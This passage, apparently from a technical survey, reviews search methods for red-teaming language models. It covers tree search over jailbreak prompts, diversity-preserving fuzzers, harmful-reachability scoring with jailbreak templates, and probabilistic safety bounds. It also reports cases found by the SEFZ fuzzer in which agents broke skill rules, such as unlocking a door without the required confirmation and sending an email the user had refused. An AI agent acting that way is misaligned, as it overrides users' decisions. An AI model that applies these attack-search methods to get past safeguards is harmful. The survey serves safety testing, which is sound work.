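At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p grows, the best children count for more, and in the limit the value is the maximum. A small increase in p is enough to reverse the choice between branches P and Q. They are equal at about p = 1.46, and at p = 2 P has a value of 0.095 and Q has 0.071. Weighting by visit share also limits the influence of a new child that succeeds by luck. If it succeeds in its only trial and the other 99 trials in the branch have all failed, the mean is 0.01, the maximum is 1, and the power mean at p = 2 is 0.1.

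Dam and colleagues tested the power mean on several standard planning problems. In FrozenLake, a player crosses an icy grid and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the copying task, the program must reproduce a string of characters, here with 200 possible actions at each step. PocMan is a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only the nearby part of the maze. The figures below are success rates for FrozenLake and scores for the other two.

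| Task | Simulations | Mean | Power mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (p = 2.2) | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| FrozenLake (p = 2.2) | 262,144 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Copying (p = 3) | 512 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Copying (p = 3) | 8,192 | 24.5 | 36.0 | 27.9 |
| PocMan (p = 10) | 1,024 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 14.8 |
| PocMan (p = 10) | 65,536 | 32.4 | 53.3 | 15.0 |

With many simulations, the power mean was clearly better than both alternatives. The maximum never clearly beat it in these tasks, and in PocMan scored less than half as much as the ordinary mean. But at the smallest budgets, the reported ranges for the two means overlapped in all three tasks. Even those budgets are at least as large as the 500 queries GPTFuzzer allows per question, and in FrozenLake the search spends its budget again on every move. Dam and colleagues also chose p by raising it until performance started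 to fall, and a tester with 500 queries would not have enough to do this. These results therefore give little reason to replace the ordinary mean in a small fuzzing run.

A fourth method, MENTS, uses a softmax function to combine the values of a node's children. It did much better than the other three with few simulations, reaching 0.28 in FrozenLake and 54.1 in PocMan at the smallest budgets. But it was well behind the power mean in a task where a robot looks for valuable rocks. MENTS also has its own rule for choosing actions, so its early lead may have had nothing to do with how it passes rewards back.

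The power mean also has a weaker guarantee. Dam and colleagues prove that its error at the root goes to zero as trials increase, but their bound on that error shrinks more slowly when p is higher. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many trials at p = 1, 100 times as many at p = 2, and ten billion times as many at p = 10. Yet p = 10 was the better of the two finite values tested in PocMan, so the bound is a poor guide to performance in practice.

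### Credit across the turns of a conversation

In a tree of conversations, the ancestors of a node are the earlier turns. Whether a conversation succeeded usually becomes clear only after later turns, and the search then passes the same reward back to every ancestor. An opening message can therefore have a high mean reward because of what the tester wrote three turns later.

Suppose there are two openings, X and Y, and a later message Z that makes the target fail 40 percent of the time after either one. The search happens to try Z ten times after X and gets four failures. After Y, it tries weaker messages ten times and gets none. X now has a mean of 0.4 and Y a mean of zero, although the openings are equally good. UCT will favour X, so most of the later failures will also be found in X's branch. The tree does not correct this by itself, because it stores Z after X and Z after Y as different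 nodes, and finding failures at one does not lead the search to try the other.

Conversely, an opening may be essential for a later failure but collect a series of zero rewards, and so a low mean, because the search followed it with poor messages.

These means are still useful for choosing where to continue, because conversations that began with X did produce failures and the search can reach them. The means are much less useful to a developer who wants to know which turn made the model fail. To measure an opening's effect, a tester must change only the opening and keep the later messages fixed. If the true failure rates for two openings were 40 and 20 percent, the difference would be two standard errors with 40 conversations per opening. At three turns each, comparing this one pair would take 240 queries, almost half of a 500-query budget. The fixed messages may also stop making sense when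 the target replies differently to the new opening.

The search by Yu, Bastian and colleagues has a similar difficulty with plans. An early mistake, such as a wrongly defined variable, can spoil everything after it, and the resulting score also lowers the mean scores of the correct steps. If the score is low, the program may also try to repair the code. The plan that produced the faulty version then receives the reward of the repaired one, so a mediocre plan can look good because the repair worked.

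More frequent rewards would help to tell the turns apart. Feng and colleagues search over the steps of a single answer rather than the turns of a conversation, and they assume that the reward is zero until the last step. Ordinary MCTS must then finish an answer before it can update the tree, but their search can pass back a reward predicted by a network after any step. To train the network, they use either the final reward as the target for every step, or a target that also draws on the network's predictions for later steps.

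A network of this kind could assign credit within a conversation by comparing its predictions before and after each turn. If the predicted chance of failure were 5 percent at the start, 5 percent after the first turn, and 35 percent after the second, the second turn would get all the credit for the increase and the opening would get none. But the network would need many finished conversations to train on, and if those came from a search that had always followed X with Z, it could learn to overvalue X too.

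## Keeping the search from finding the same failure repeatedly

A yes-or-no judge gives the same reward to the hundredth failure of one kind as to the first, so a search that only maximises reward uses more and more of its queries on whichever family of prompts causes failures most often.

Suppose mutants of seed A make the target fail 40 percent of the time, always through the same weakness, while mutants of four other seeds fail 10 percent of the time, each seed exposing a different weakness. If A gets 460 of 500 queries and the others get ten each, the search finds about 188 failures but has only an 18 percent chance of finding all five weaknesses. With 100 queries for each seed, it finds about 80 failures and almost certainly all five weaknesses. A tester who wants to repair the model is better off with the 80 failures, because fixing A's weakness would remove 184 of the 188.

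Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, observed this narrowing in evolutionary search, which breeds new prompts from a population of earlier ones. They ran several versions of the search ten times each, with 2,000 prompts per run. The 50 highest-scoring prompts became more alike as the search went on in every version, even those that divided the population into groups to preserve variety. Some narrowing was likely anyway, because the top 50 at the start of each run were the 50 initial prompts, which came from four different collections.

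### Separate counts for the same idea

UCT's exploration bonus should counter this narrowing, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that it works poorly on text, because every paraphrase of a familiar idea has its own visit count and so earns the bonus meant for new ideas. They call this count fragmentation.

In one example, a model is solving a mathematics problem. Branches A and B use the same substitution to reach the same quadratic equation, but word it differently, while branch C uses another method. A has eight visits, and B and C have one each. Under GPTFuzzer's version of UCT with c = 0.5, A would get an exploration bonus of 0.36, and B and C would each get 0.76. If A and B shared a count of nine visits, each would get 0.34, and only C would keep the higher bonus given to less-explored branches.

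Zhang and colleagues calculate the cost of separate counts for a bandit whose actions fall into groups. All actions in a group have the same distribution of rewards, and the best group contains a single action. One rule is ordinary UCB1, with a count for each action. The other gives each group a shared count but still keeps a separate mean for each action. After a large number of trials T, the regret is approximately

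separate counts: 2 ln T × (sum of m/Δ over the poor groups)

shared counts: 2 ln T × (sum of 1/Δ over the poor groups)

where m is the number of actions in a group and Δ is the gap between its average reward and the best one. If every poor group holds m equivalent actions, separate counts cost m times as much regret in the long run.

The factor m arises because UCB1 keeps trying a poor action occasionally until its bonus, √(2 ln T / s), falls to about Δ, which takes roughly 2 ln T / Δ² trials. Paraphrases that share a count need that many trials in total, rather than that many each. For Δ = 0.2 and 500 queries, this is 311 trials for one count and about 3,100 for ten, so a fuzzer limited to 500 queries would run out long before the full tenfold reduction appeared.

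The theorem also assumes that the shared-count rule is given the correct groups in advance. A fuzzer would have to guess them, and paraphrases of a prompt do not all succeed equally often. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for trees, but only when each leaf has a fixed reward, whereas a target's completions vary.

Regret is also the wrong measure for a tester who wants distinct failures. If the most productive idea had 50 equally good paraphrases, choosing among them would add no regret, even if the search kept finding the same failure. Shared counts reduce how often the search retries poor ideas in new wording, but a high mean reward can still keep it on one successful idea.

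### Estimating familiarity with coin flips

To share counts without knowing the groups, Zhang and colleagues estimate how familiar each node is. They call the estimate a learned pseudo-count. It relies on hidden representations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each token, which tend to be similar for texts with similar content. A small add-on called a Coin-Flipping Network, first published in 2023, turns these into counts:

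1. Whenever a representation occurs in the search, the program pairs it with 20 new coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1.
2. The network learns to predict the flips from the representation by minimising the squared error. Because the flips are random, its best prediction for a representation that has occurred n times is the average of the n flips in each of the 20 positions.
3. After one occurrence, every average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. As the representation recurs, positive and negative flips cancel out. The expected square is 1/n, or 0.25 after four occurrences and 0.01 after 100.
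4. The program averages the 20 squares to reduce noise. The inverse of the result is the estimated count.

The same network makes every prediction, so training it on one representation also changes its output for similar ones. A paraphrase can therefore start with part of the original wording's count.

A node usually contains many tokens, most of them routine. The program keeps the 30 percent that look least familiar, drops isolated ones, averages the scores of the rest, and inverts the average to get the node's pseudo-count, C. The search then picks the child with the highest value of

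score = mean reward + c · √(ln(M + 1) / C)

where M is the sum of the pseudo-counts of all the children. Only the bonus changes. The mean reward still depends on the actual visits.

In one geometry problem, two branches that continued the same algebra had pseudo-counts of 11.8 and 12.5, while a branch that used a different theorem had 8.5. In a larger test, similar branches shared counts much less. After 16 training updates on one branch, the pseudo-counts of siblings with the same reasoning pattern rose by an average of 5.5 percent, and those of other siblings fell by 3.2 percent. A truly shared counter would have risen by 16, one for each update.

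Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of competition mathematics problems. They trained two small models using pseudo-counts, then kept the models fixed while comparing the two kinds of count in the final search. Pseudo-counts raised average accuracy by 3.79 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B (from 29.00 to 32.79 percent) and by 2.71 points for Qwen3-4B (from 63.79 to 66.50 percent). On questions that required looking up documents, two other small models gained only 0.58 and 0.45 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest these gains were smaller because the searches branched less, averaging 1.82 effective branches at the first level, compared with 4.05 in mathematics.

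These results suggest a benefit for fuzzing, since a tree of rewritten prompts is full of near-copies, but this is an inference. Zhang and colleagues froze the network during the final searches, so the pseudo-counts reflected what had come up in training and did not rise when the search repeated an idea. The gains therefore show that it helped to favour reasoning that was rare in training, rather than to track what the current search had already tried. A fuzzer would need to update the network during the search. It would also need hidden representations, which it could take from its own rewriting model if the target is available only through a public interface.

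### Merging similar nodes

A search can also merge similar nodes. After each expansion, *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) converts every new node into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and clusters nodes with similar embeddings into one "hyper-node". The original nodes stay inside it, and the search expands them in order of their scores. *Chopping Trees* (2025) merges new children before they join the search and continues from a single representative. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) uses entailment instead of embeddings, grouping steps when a language model predicts that they have equivalent meanings.

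All three methods are for reasoning problems, where two phrasings of the same step usually lead to the same answer. In fuzzing, a target may respond differently to two phrasings of the same prompt, so keeping only one could discard the one that works. Keeping both in a hyper-node avoids this. But merging saves queries only if the program does it before sending the prompts to the target, when it can compare only their wording.

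The result also depends heavily on how the program measures similarity and forms groups. Shelar and Desell compared two measures on an archive of 3,139 prompts, the distance between embeddings and whether a model predicted that two prompts implied each other. They combined each measure with two ways of forming groups. In leader-based grouping, a prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the group's best-scoring member. In chain-based grouping, a prompt can join by being close to other members, so a group can grow until some of its members have nothing in common.

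| Similarity measure | Grouping | Off-topic members in the archive | Groups at the end of a new search (median) | Mean score of the top 50 prompts (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Chain | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment | Leader | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment | Chain | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |

Grouping by entailment and chains put 96 percent of the grouped prompts in the archive into one group. A tree search that merged nodes this way would treat unrelated prompts as repeats. Shelar and Desell identified off-topic members partly from ancestry and partly with another embedding model, and reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand. Using embeddings in the check may have slightly favoured the embedding-based groups, but hardly enough to explain a gap between 1.7 and 80.6 percent.

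The version with the worst groups still tied for the highest score in the new searches, so a tester who looked only at the scores would not have noticed that the groups had collapsed. The score differences between the two grouping methods were too uncertain to rank them, and neither method consistently kept the top prompts more varied.

### Keeping the best input in each category

Quality-diversity search looks for the best input of each kind rather than the best input overall. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, dates from 2015 and keeps an archive as a grid, with cells defined by features the tester chooses. The program stores each new input in its matching cell if the cell is empty or the input scores higher than the current occupant. Each cell holds only one input, so a thousand successes in the same cell leave a single entry. A mediocre input can survive in a cell with no competition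 and later produce a good mutant that belongs in another cell.

Rainbow Teaming brought this approach to language models in 2024. It sorts prompts by features such as risk category and style, according to *RainbowPlus* (2025). Two methods extended it the same year. Ferret ranks prompts by expected effectiveness, and Ruby Teaming adds a memory of earlier prompts. *RainbowPlus* and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* continued this work in 2025.

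*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) uses a grid of 216 cells, which combine six strategies, six text encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search ran for up to 30 generations of 30 prompts and filled 36 cells. That count can overstate the number of weaknesses found, because an empty cell accepts any prompt, including one that the target refused. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, no cell held a success. Two cells may also contain a short and a long version of the same prompt. The judge checked only for refusal phrases, and Mitra estimates from 50 responses that it misclassified about 12 percent of them.

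Categories chosen in advance also limit what an archive can keep. If two unrelated weaknesses fall into the same cell, the archive drops the one with the lower score. A finer grid would make this less common, but it takes more queries to fill. A tree search could use the same grid by giving a reward only when a prompt fills a cell with its first failure or scores higher than the failure already there. The mean reward of a branch that kept producing the same kind of failure would then fall.

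### Adding novelty to the reward

Another approach adds novelty to the reward itself, without fixed categories. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this in SEFZ, a fuzzer for agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as managing documents. Many skills include safety rules, such as requiring the agent to ask the user before deleting anything. SEFZ sends requests that a legitimate user might make and checks whether the agent breaks the skill's rules.

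The program records the agent's actions as a graph and translates each rule into a forbidden path. The deletion rule, for example, forbids a path from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A run scores one third if the start of the path appears in the record, two thirds if the end appears too, and full marks if a path connects them without a confirmation. Partial credit gives the search some guidance before it finds any violation, since even a run in which the user confirmed the deletion scores two thirds.

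To measure novelty, SEFZ breaks the record down into features. Each combines a type of event, a type of link to another event and a security label, such as "changes something" or "handles sensitive data". The novelty of a run is the share of its features that no earlier run contained. The reward is

0.7 × proximity + 0.3 × novelty

where proximity is the credit for the rule that the run came closest to breaking. A run that scores two thirds earns 0.47 if it contains nothing new and 0.62 if half its features are new. A first violation earns a bonus of 50, and a repeat earns 10. Repeats thus pay less than new discoveries but still far more than any run without a violation, which can earn at most 0.77. The selection rule expects rewards between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues do not explain how the bonuses fit that scale.

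SEFZ uses no tree and chooses among five families of changes to a request by Thompson sampling. This bandit method keeps a probability distribution for each option's average reward, draws a random value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. SEFZ also favours starting requests aimed at the rules it has come least close to breaking, so that it does not spend all its effort on one easily broken rule.

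The search stops after 50 episodes, after 15 in a row without a new violation, or once it has covered every rule. Stopping after 15 saves time, but the search can miss rare violations. If each episode still had a 10 percent chance of finding something new, 15 episodes in a row would find nothing new 21 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues ran SEFZ on 402 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, and found violations in 120 of them (29.9 percent). They count 26 as previously unknown, security-relevant violations in deployed skills. In one, the agent unlocked a front door without the confirmation the skill required. In another, it sent an email after the user had refused, on the grounds that the user had already supplied the details. For 46 of the 120 skills, a language model had rated all the safety rules as well written, so reading the rules would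 not have been enough to find the problems. Fuzzing took 11 minutes per skill on average.

The full program found violations in 17 of 50 sampled skills. It found them in 11 when random choices replaced the bandit, in 8 when fixed paraphrase templates replaced a language model's rewrites, and in 12 without the record of earlier attempts that guides new rewrites. Li and colleagues did not test a version without the novelty term, so these results do not show whether that term helped.

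### What counts as a different failure

SEFZ gives credit for any new feature, even if it is unrelated to a violation, so an agent can earn credit by opening an extra file for a harmless reason. The damage is limited because the features eventually run out. Four types of event, three types of link and five basic labels allow only 60 combinations, although the program also uses finer labels. Text has no such limit, so if a fuzzer measured novelty by the distance between embeddings, a rewriting model could keep earning credit by changing the subject or adding irrelevant sentences.

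Suppose a fuzzer uses the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights with a yes-or-no judge. A branch whose prompts are always entirely new but never make the target fail has a mean reward of 0.30. A branch that makes the target fail 40 percent of the time with familiar prompts has a mean of 0.28, so it ranks below the branch that finds no failures. Multiplying novelty by the judge's verdict would prevent this, because only failures would then receive a reward. But novelty would give no guidance before the first failure, when it is most useful to a search with a yes-or-no judge.

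Counting high-scoring prompts does not show how varied they are. In Shelar and Desell's experiment, the version with embeddings and chains produced 21 groups whose best prompt scored at least 0.9, and these covered 20 topics. The version with entailment and chains left 70 prompts that scored at least 0.9 outside any group, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from the same starting prompt. Topics are also an imperfect measure of variety, because a weakness can affect many topics and prompts on the same topic can expose different weaknesses.

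For someone repairing a system, two failures are the same if one fix removes both. By this standard, Li and colleagues' 120 faulty skills contain at least 120 problems for their maintainers, since each skill needs its own correction. Someone designing a format for skills may count far fewer, because six recurring flaws explain most of the violations. One of these flaws is a safety rule that uses a word such as "confirm" without defining it. A developer could train a language model against one failure and then rerun the prompts that caused the others to see which failures remain. This would be a more direct test than comparing the prompts, but training might also change unrelated behaviour, and each failure would need several new queries because completions vary.

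## Searching the tree of possible completions

A tester who can read a model's next-token probabilities can fix the prompt and search the tree of possible completions. Each node is a prefix, the tokens generated so far. Each edge adds one token and is labeled with the model's probability for that token given the prefix, so the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities along its path.

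Ordinary sampling follows one path at a time, which is slow when failures are rare. If one completion in 1,000 is a failure, a tester needs about 3,000 completions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. Measuring the failure rate takes even more completions. At a rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 contains three failures on average but could easily contain one or five, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100,000 completions.

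Much of this effort is repetition. If the model gives the same refusal 90 percent of the time, about 2,700 of the 3,000 completions will be copies of it. In the tree, that refusal is a single path with a probability of 0.9, and the judge has to label it only once.

### Adding up the harmful paths

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, use these probabilities to calculate harmful reachability, the total probability of all completions of L tokens that a judge labels harmful:

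reachability = sum of P(completion | prompt) over all harmful completions

The full sum is infeasible to compute, because every extra token multiplies the number of paths by the size of the vocabulary. Bounded continuation analysis therefore keeps only the most likely next tokens at each prefix, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches α or there are k of them. In the experiments, α was 0.99, k was 2 and the depth L was 8, so a tree had at most 2⁸, or 256, leaves. The program assigns the probability of the discarded tokens to an end state called "unknown" and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

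This way of cutting the tree comes from LLMChecker, a tool that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) presented in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. LLMChecker represents text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and passes it to a general verification program, which calculates the probability that the text will ever have a property the tester specifies. For example, LLMChecker calculated that Gemma-7B, given the opening words of *Lolita*, had a 33 percent probability of closely reproducing the next five tokens, compared with 6 percent for the smaller Gemma-2B.

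LLMChecker was slow when many tokens were plausible. With up to 15 tokens at each of five steps, the tree for Llama 2 had about 188,000 states. It took more than five hours to build and almost four more to check. Kapoor and colleagues speed up construction by processing all prefixes of the same length in batches, so the number of rounds grows with the depth of the tree instead of its size.

Once the tree is complete, the judge gives each leaf a value of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The program then works back to the root. The value of a prefix s is

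V(s) = sum of P(s → t) × V(t)

over the prefixes t that are one token longer. This is backward induction. Suppose the model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.80 and with token B with probability 0.15, and the program discards the remaining 0.05. Each answer then has one more token:

| First token | Harmless ending | Harmful ending | Discarded | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.80) | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
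| B (0.15) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The value of the root is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.106. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would produce the harmless answer that starts with A and miss the harmful ones. The discarded branches have a total probability of 0.073, so the true probability of a harmful answer is between 0.106 and 0.179.

Backward induction resembles reward backpropagation but weights each child by the model's probabilities instead of by its share of the visits. B has a weight of 0.15 no matter how the program explores the tree. If the judge labels only the leaves, adding up the probabilities of the harmful paths gives the same answer, but backward induction can also handle rules about what happens partway through a completion.

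### What two tokens and eight steps leave out

If the program always reaches α before the cap of k tokens, the tree keeps at least α^L of the total probability, which is 92 percent for α = 0.99 and L = 8. This guarantee fails when the two likeliest tokens add up to less than 0.99. If they held 95 percent of the probability at every step, the tree would keep 66 percent of the total, and at 85 percent it would keep only 27 percent.

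The two most likely next tokens often hold less than 99 percent of the probability. Gross and colleagues measured next-token probabilities on 153 prompts and found that, on average, it took the three most likely tokens to exceed 90 percent in the Gemma models, and more than three in Llama 2. The opening of a refusal is probably more predictable than ordinary text, so less probability may be lost there. Kapoor and colleagues do not report how much probability their trees kept.

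Discarded branches count as not harmful, so discarding them can only make reachability too low. This makes a high value easier to interpret than a low one. A reachability of 0.9 means the tree kept at least 90 percent of the probability, but a reachability of 0.002 could mean that the model is safe or that most harmful answers start with its third most likely token.

Eight tokens are only about six English words, which is rarely enough for the judge to detect harmful content, so it probably responds mainly to whether the answer begins by complying. Kapoor and colleagues cite Qi and co-workers (2025), who found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The opening should therefore be informative, but a model can start by agreeing and then give a useless answer, or start with a warning and then supply what the user asked for. A judge that sees only the first eight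 tokens would misclassify both.

### How well reachability predicts sampled failures

Kapoor and colleagues tested four small open models from 2024 on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. They also put the requests into 18 existing jailbreak templates and recorded the highest reachability across the templates. They define generative-attack susceptibility as the highest reachability among the prompts an attacker has tried.

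| Target model | ASR with greedy decoding | Reachability, plain requests | Highest reachability, 18 templates | Rank correlation with sampled ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.53 |

The four models look equally safe on plain requests under greedy decoding, but their reachability differs by a factor of about 100. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per request, so almost any test that considers other answers would reveal more. If Mistral-7B had a 21 percent chance of giving a harmful answer to each request, ten sampled completions would include at least one harmful answer about 91 percent of the time. The tree is more useful when reachability is low. Measuring a rate of 0.002 with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 2,000 sampled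 completions, while a tree has at most 256 leaves and takes at most 255 next-token calculations to build, about as many as 32 completions of eight tokens.

With the templates, the sampled ASR was 100 percent for three of the models and 76.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. This ASR counted a request as a success if the judge flagged any of its 1,800 completions, 100 for each template. Even a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce at least one flag 83 percent of the time. Reachability still separated these models because it measures how likely a harmful completion is.

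To check reachability against real samples, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with the 18 templates, sampled 100 completions for each of the 540 prompts, and had a different judge label them. They then ranked the prompts by reachability and by sampled ASR, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Reachability in the short trees therefore predicted a good deal about full answers, but it ranked many prompts in the wrong order.

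Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request gave an ASR 2.6 to 7.4 times as high as choosing a template at random. Random choice is a weak baseline because some templates work well on most requests, and always using the template with the best overall record would be a stronger one. Reachability was still positively associated with attack success in a regression that allowed for differences between templates and between requests, so it seems to add information about individual combinations of template and request.

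### Reachability as a score for prompts

Reachability gives every prompt a score, so it can also guide a search over prompts. Kapoor and colleagues tried this in TAP, which keeps the highest-scoring prompts at each level. They generated two variations of each surviving prompt, kept the best three, and went three levels deep. In half of the searches, they used reachability instead of the judge's score. A search succeeded if the judge gave at least one of the target's responses 10 out of 10.

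They ran each search 120 times on each of four models. The first three columns of figures in the table show how often the search's final prompt had succeeded. The last two show how often only one of the two searches found a success when the judge made the final choice in both.

| Target model | Judge prunes and chooses | Reachability prunes, judge chooses | Reachability prunes and chooses | Only judge-guided search succeeds | Only reachability-guided search succeeds |
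|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% | 8.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 8.3% |

Reachability worked about as well as the judge for pruning. Its largest lead was on the DeepSeek model, where it alone succeeded in 21 runs and the judge-guided search alone succeeded in ten. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time. (The last two figures for Llama do not correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 120, so some runs may be missing.)

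Reachability was a poor way to choose the final prompt. When a search had found a success, reachability picked a successful prompt only 41 to 59 percent of the time. One likely reason is that it measures the probability of a harmful opening, whereas success depended on the one full response the target had given. Letting the judge choose necessarily restored the full success rate, because the same judge defined success.

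On every model, each search succeeded in some runs where the other failed. Counting a run as a success if either search succeeded raised the success rate to between 52 and 82 percent. But running both searches takes twice as many queries, and a second judge-guided search with different random choices would find some new failures too. Without a comparison to two judge-guided searches, it is unclear how much of the gain came from using two different scores. Scoring a prompt by reachability can also require 256 judge labels, while the judge-guided search needs one per prompt.

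The experiment with PAIR, a method that refines a single prompt over up to ten queries, gave similar results. With reachability, PAIR found about as many successes as with the judge on three models, but fewer on Mistral-7B (43.8 versus 53.8 percent). Reachability was again a poor criterion for choosing the final prompt.

### Lower bounds from an unfinished tree

Bounded continuation analysis expands every prefix it keeps, including the ones that lead only to refusals. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead expand the most promising prefix first and can follow it for up to 128 tokens:

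1. Before the search, the program obtains 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from a model without restrictions. It compares the hidden representations of the two groups, and the difference between their averages gives a "harmful direction".
2. It scores every unexpanded prefix by how closely the prefix's representations align with this direction, with an allowance for short prefixes, and multiplies the result by the prefix's probability.
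3. It takes the prefix with the highest score and adds its likeliest next tokens, 10 or 20 in the experiments.
4. If the judge labels one of the new prefixes harmful, the program adds that prefix's probability to a running total and stops expanding it. Otherwise, the prefix stays in the tree.
5. After using half of its budget, the program extends the most promising prefixes with the likeliest token at each step, until they become harmful or reach the maximum length.

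The running total is a lower bound on the probability of harm. The harmful branches do not overlap, so the program counts no completion twice, and exploring more of the tree can only add to the total. A poor harmful direction lowers the bound but leaves it valid, because the direction affects only the order in which the program expands prefixes.

The proof assumes that a harmful prefix stays harmful whatever follows it. This is true if the judge is a list of forbidden words, as in most of the experiments, because a word that has appeared can't disappear later. It is less clear if the judge evaluates meaning, since a model may begin what looks like a dangerous explanation and then turn it into a warning. The bound also assumes that the judge's labels are correct, so a refusal that mentions a forbidden word adds to the total like any other flagged answer.

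The usual alternative is a confidence interval calculated from sampled completions. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval. If a tester samples n completions and sees no failure, its 95 percent version runs from zero to

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 95, the upper end of the interval is 3.8 percent. The lower end stays at zero until the first failure appears, and even then the interval has a 5 percent risk of being wrong, whereas the bound from the tree has no such risk.

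Nazeri and colleagues compared sampling with tree search on Phi-4 and two Llama models from 2024. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens per setting, enough for only 11 to 95 sampled completions in the first two experiments. Sampling found no failures in most settings, while tree search usually found some and gave a positive bound. In one experiment, tree search found a token that the model rarely produced but that was regularly among its ten most likely. After that token, the model gave harmful answers. Ordinary sampling would almost never have produced the token, and a tree that kept only two tokens per step would have discarded it.

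The tree's highest lower bound in any experiment was about 1.3 in a million, and many were below one in a billion. When sampling found failures, its results were far more informative. For one prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, 8.6 percent of sampled completions were failures, which gave a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 2.4 percent, while the tree gave a lower bound of four in a billion. For another prompt, sampling gave 10 percent and the tree gave less than one in a trillion.

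The gap arises because a model can express the same harmful answer in a huge number of ways. If each token has a probability of one half, a particular 30-token wording has a probability of about one in a billion. The tree search has to find these wordings one by one, whereas a harmful sampled completion counts as a failure whatever its wording. The method is therefore good at finding an example that proves a failure is possible, but poor at estimating how often failures occur.

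Showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound on the probability of harm, rather than a lower one. To get an upper bound, a search has to confirm that most of the probability leads to harmless completions. *BEAVER* (2025) tracks both bounds. It divides the leaves of its tree into complete responses that satisfy a rule, complete responses that break it, and incomplete responses. The probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the responses that break the rule, and at most that total plus the probability of the incomplete ones. In the example with the 90 percent refusal, finding that one path would limit the probability of harm to 10 percent. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would require confirming that 99.9 percent of the probability leads to harmless completions, including most of the model's less common answers.

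*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry in a simpler problem, deciding whether any harmful response above a chosen likelihood exists. Finding one example proves that such a response exists, while an unsuccessful search proves only that the explored part of the tree contains none.

### Rewriting one completion at a time

A tester can also look for rare completions without building a tree. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use transition path sampling, a method that physicists and chemists developed to study rare events such as changes of state. It starts from one completion and repeatedly rewrites it. At each step, the program picks a random position, keeps everything before it, and has the model generate the rest again. It then compares the scores of the old and new completions. If the score measures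 how unusual a completion is, the program always accepts a more unusual one. It accepts one that scores lower by an amount d with probability

e^(−λd)

where λ sets the strength of the preference. With λ = 1, the program accepts a drop of one point 37 percent of the time. These occasional steps back keep it from getting stuck, much as a tree search benefits from returning to nodes that look worse.

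The resulting sample over-represents unusual completions by a known factor. With λ = 1, a completion that scores 12 is over-represented by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, relative to one that scores 8. Dividing by these factors and combining runs with different values of λ gives an estimate of how often the model would produce each score under ordinary sampling.

Dorman and colleagues tested transition path sampling on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often the model wrote text that was hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. Ordinary sampling and transition path sampling each used about 400 million tokens. Ordinary sampling produced few or no examples of the most extreme scores, while transition path sampling produced many and could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower. The estimates at the extremes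 were still rough. Some changed by nearly their full size when the runs were made twice as long, so Dorman and colleagues trust only their order of magnitude.

Unexpectedly, many of the least readable rare completions repeated a syllable over and over. The model assigned this text quite a high probability, even though no child's story contains anything like it, so a search limited to improbable completions would have missed it.

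This method depends on a graded score. With a yes-or-no judge, nearly every completion scores zero, so the program accepts each rewrite and searches at random until it finds a failure. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother measure that correlates with the failure. Such a measure is difficult to find for harmful content, for the same reasons that graded rewards are hard to design in prompt search. The experiments did not involve harmful content.

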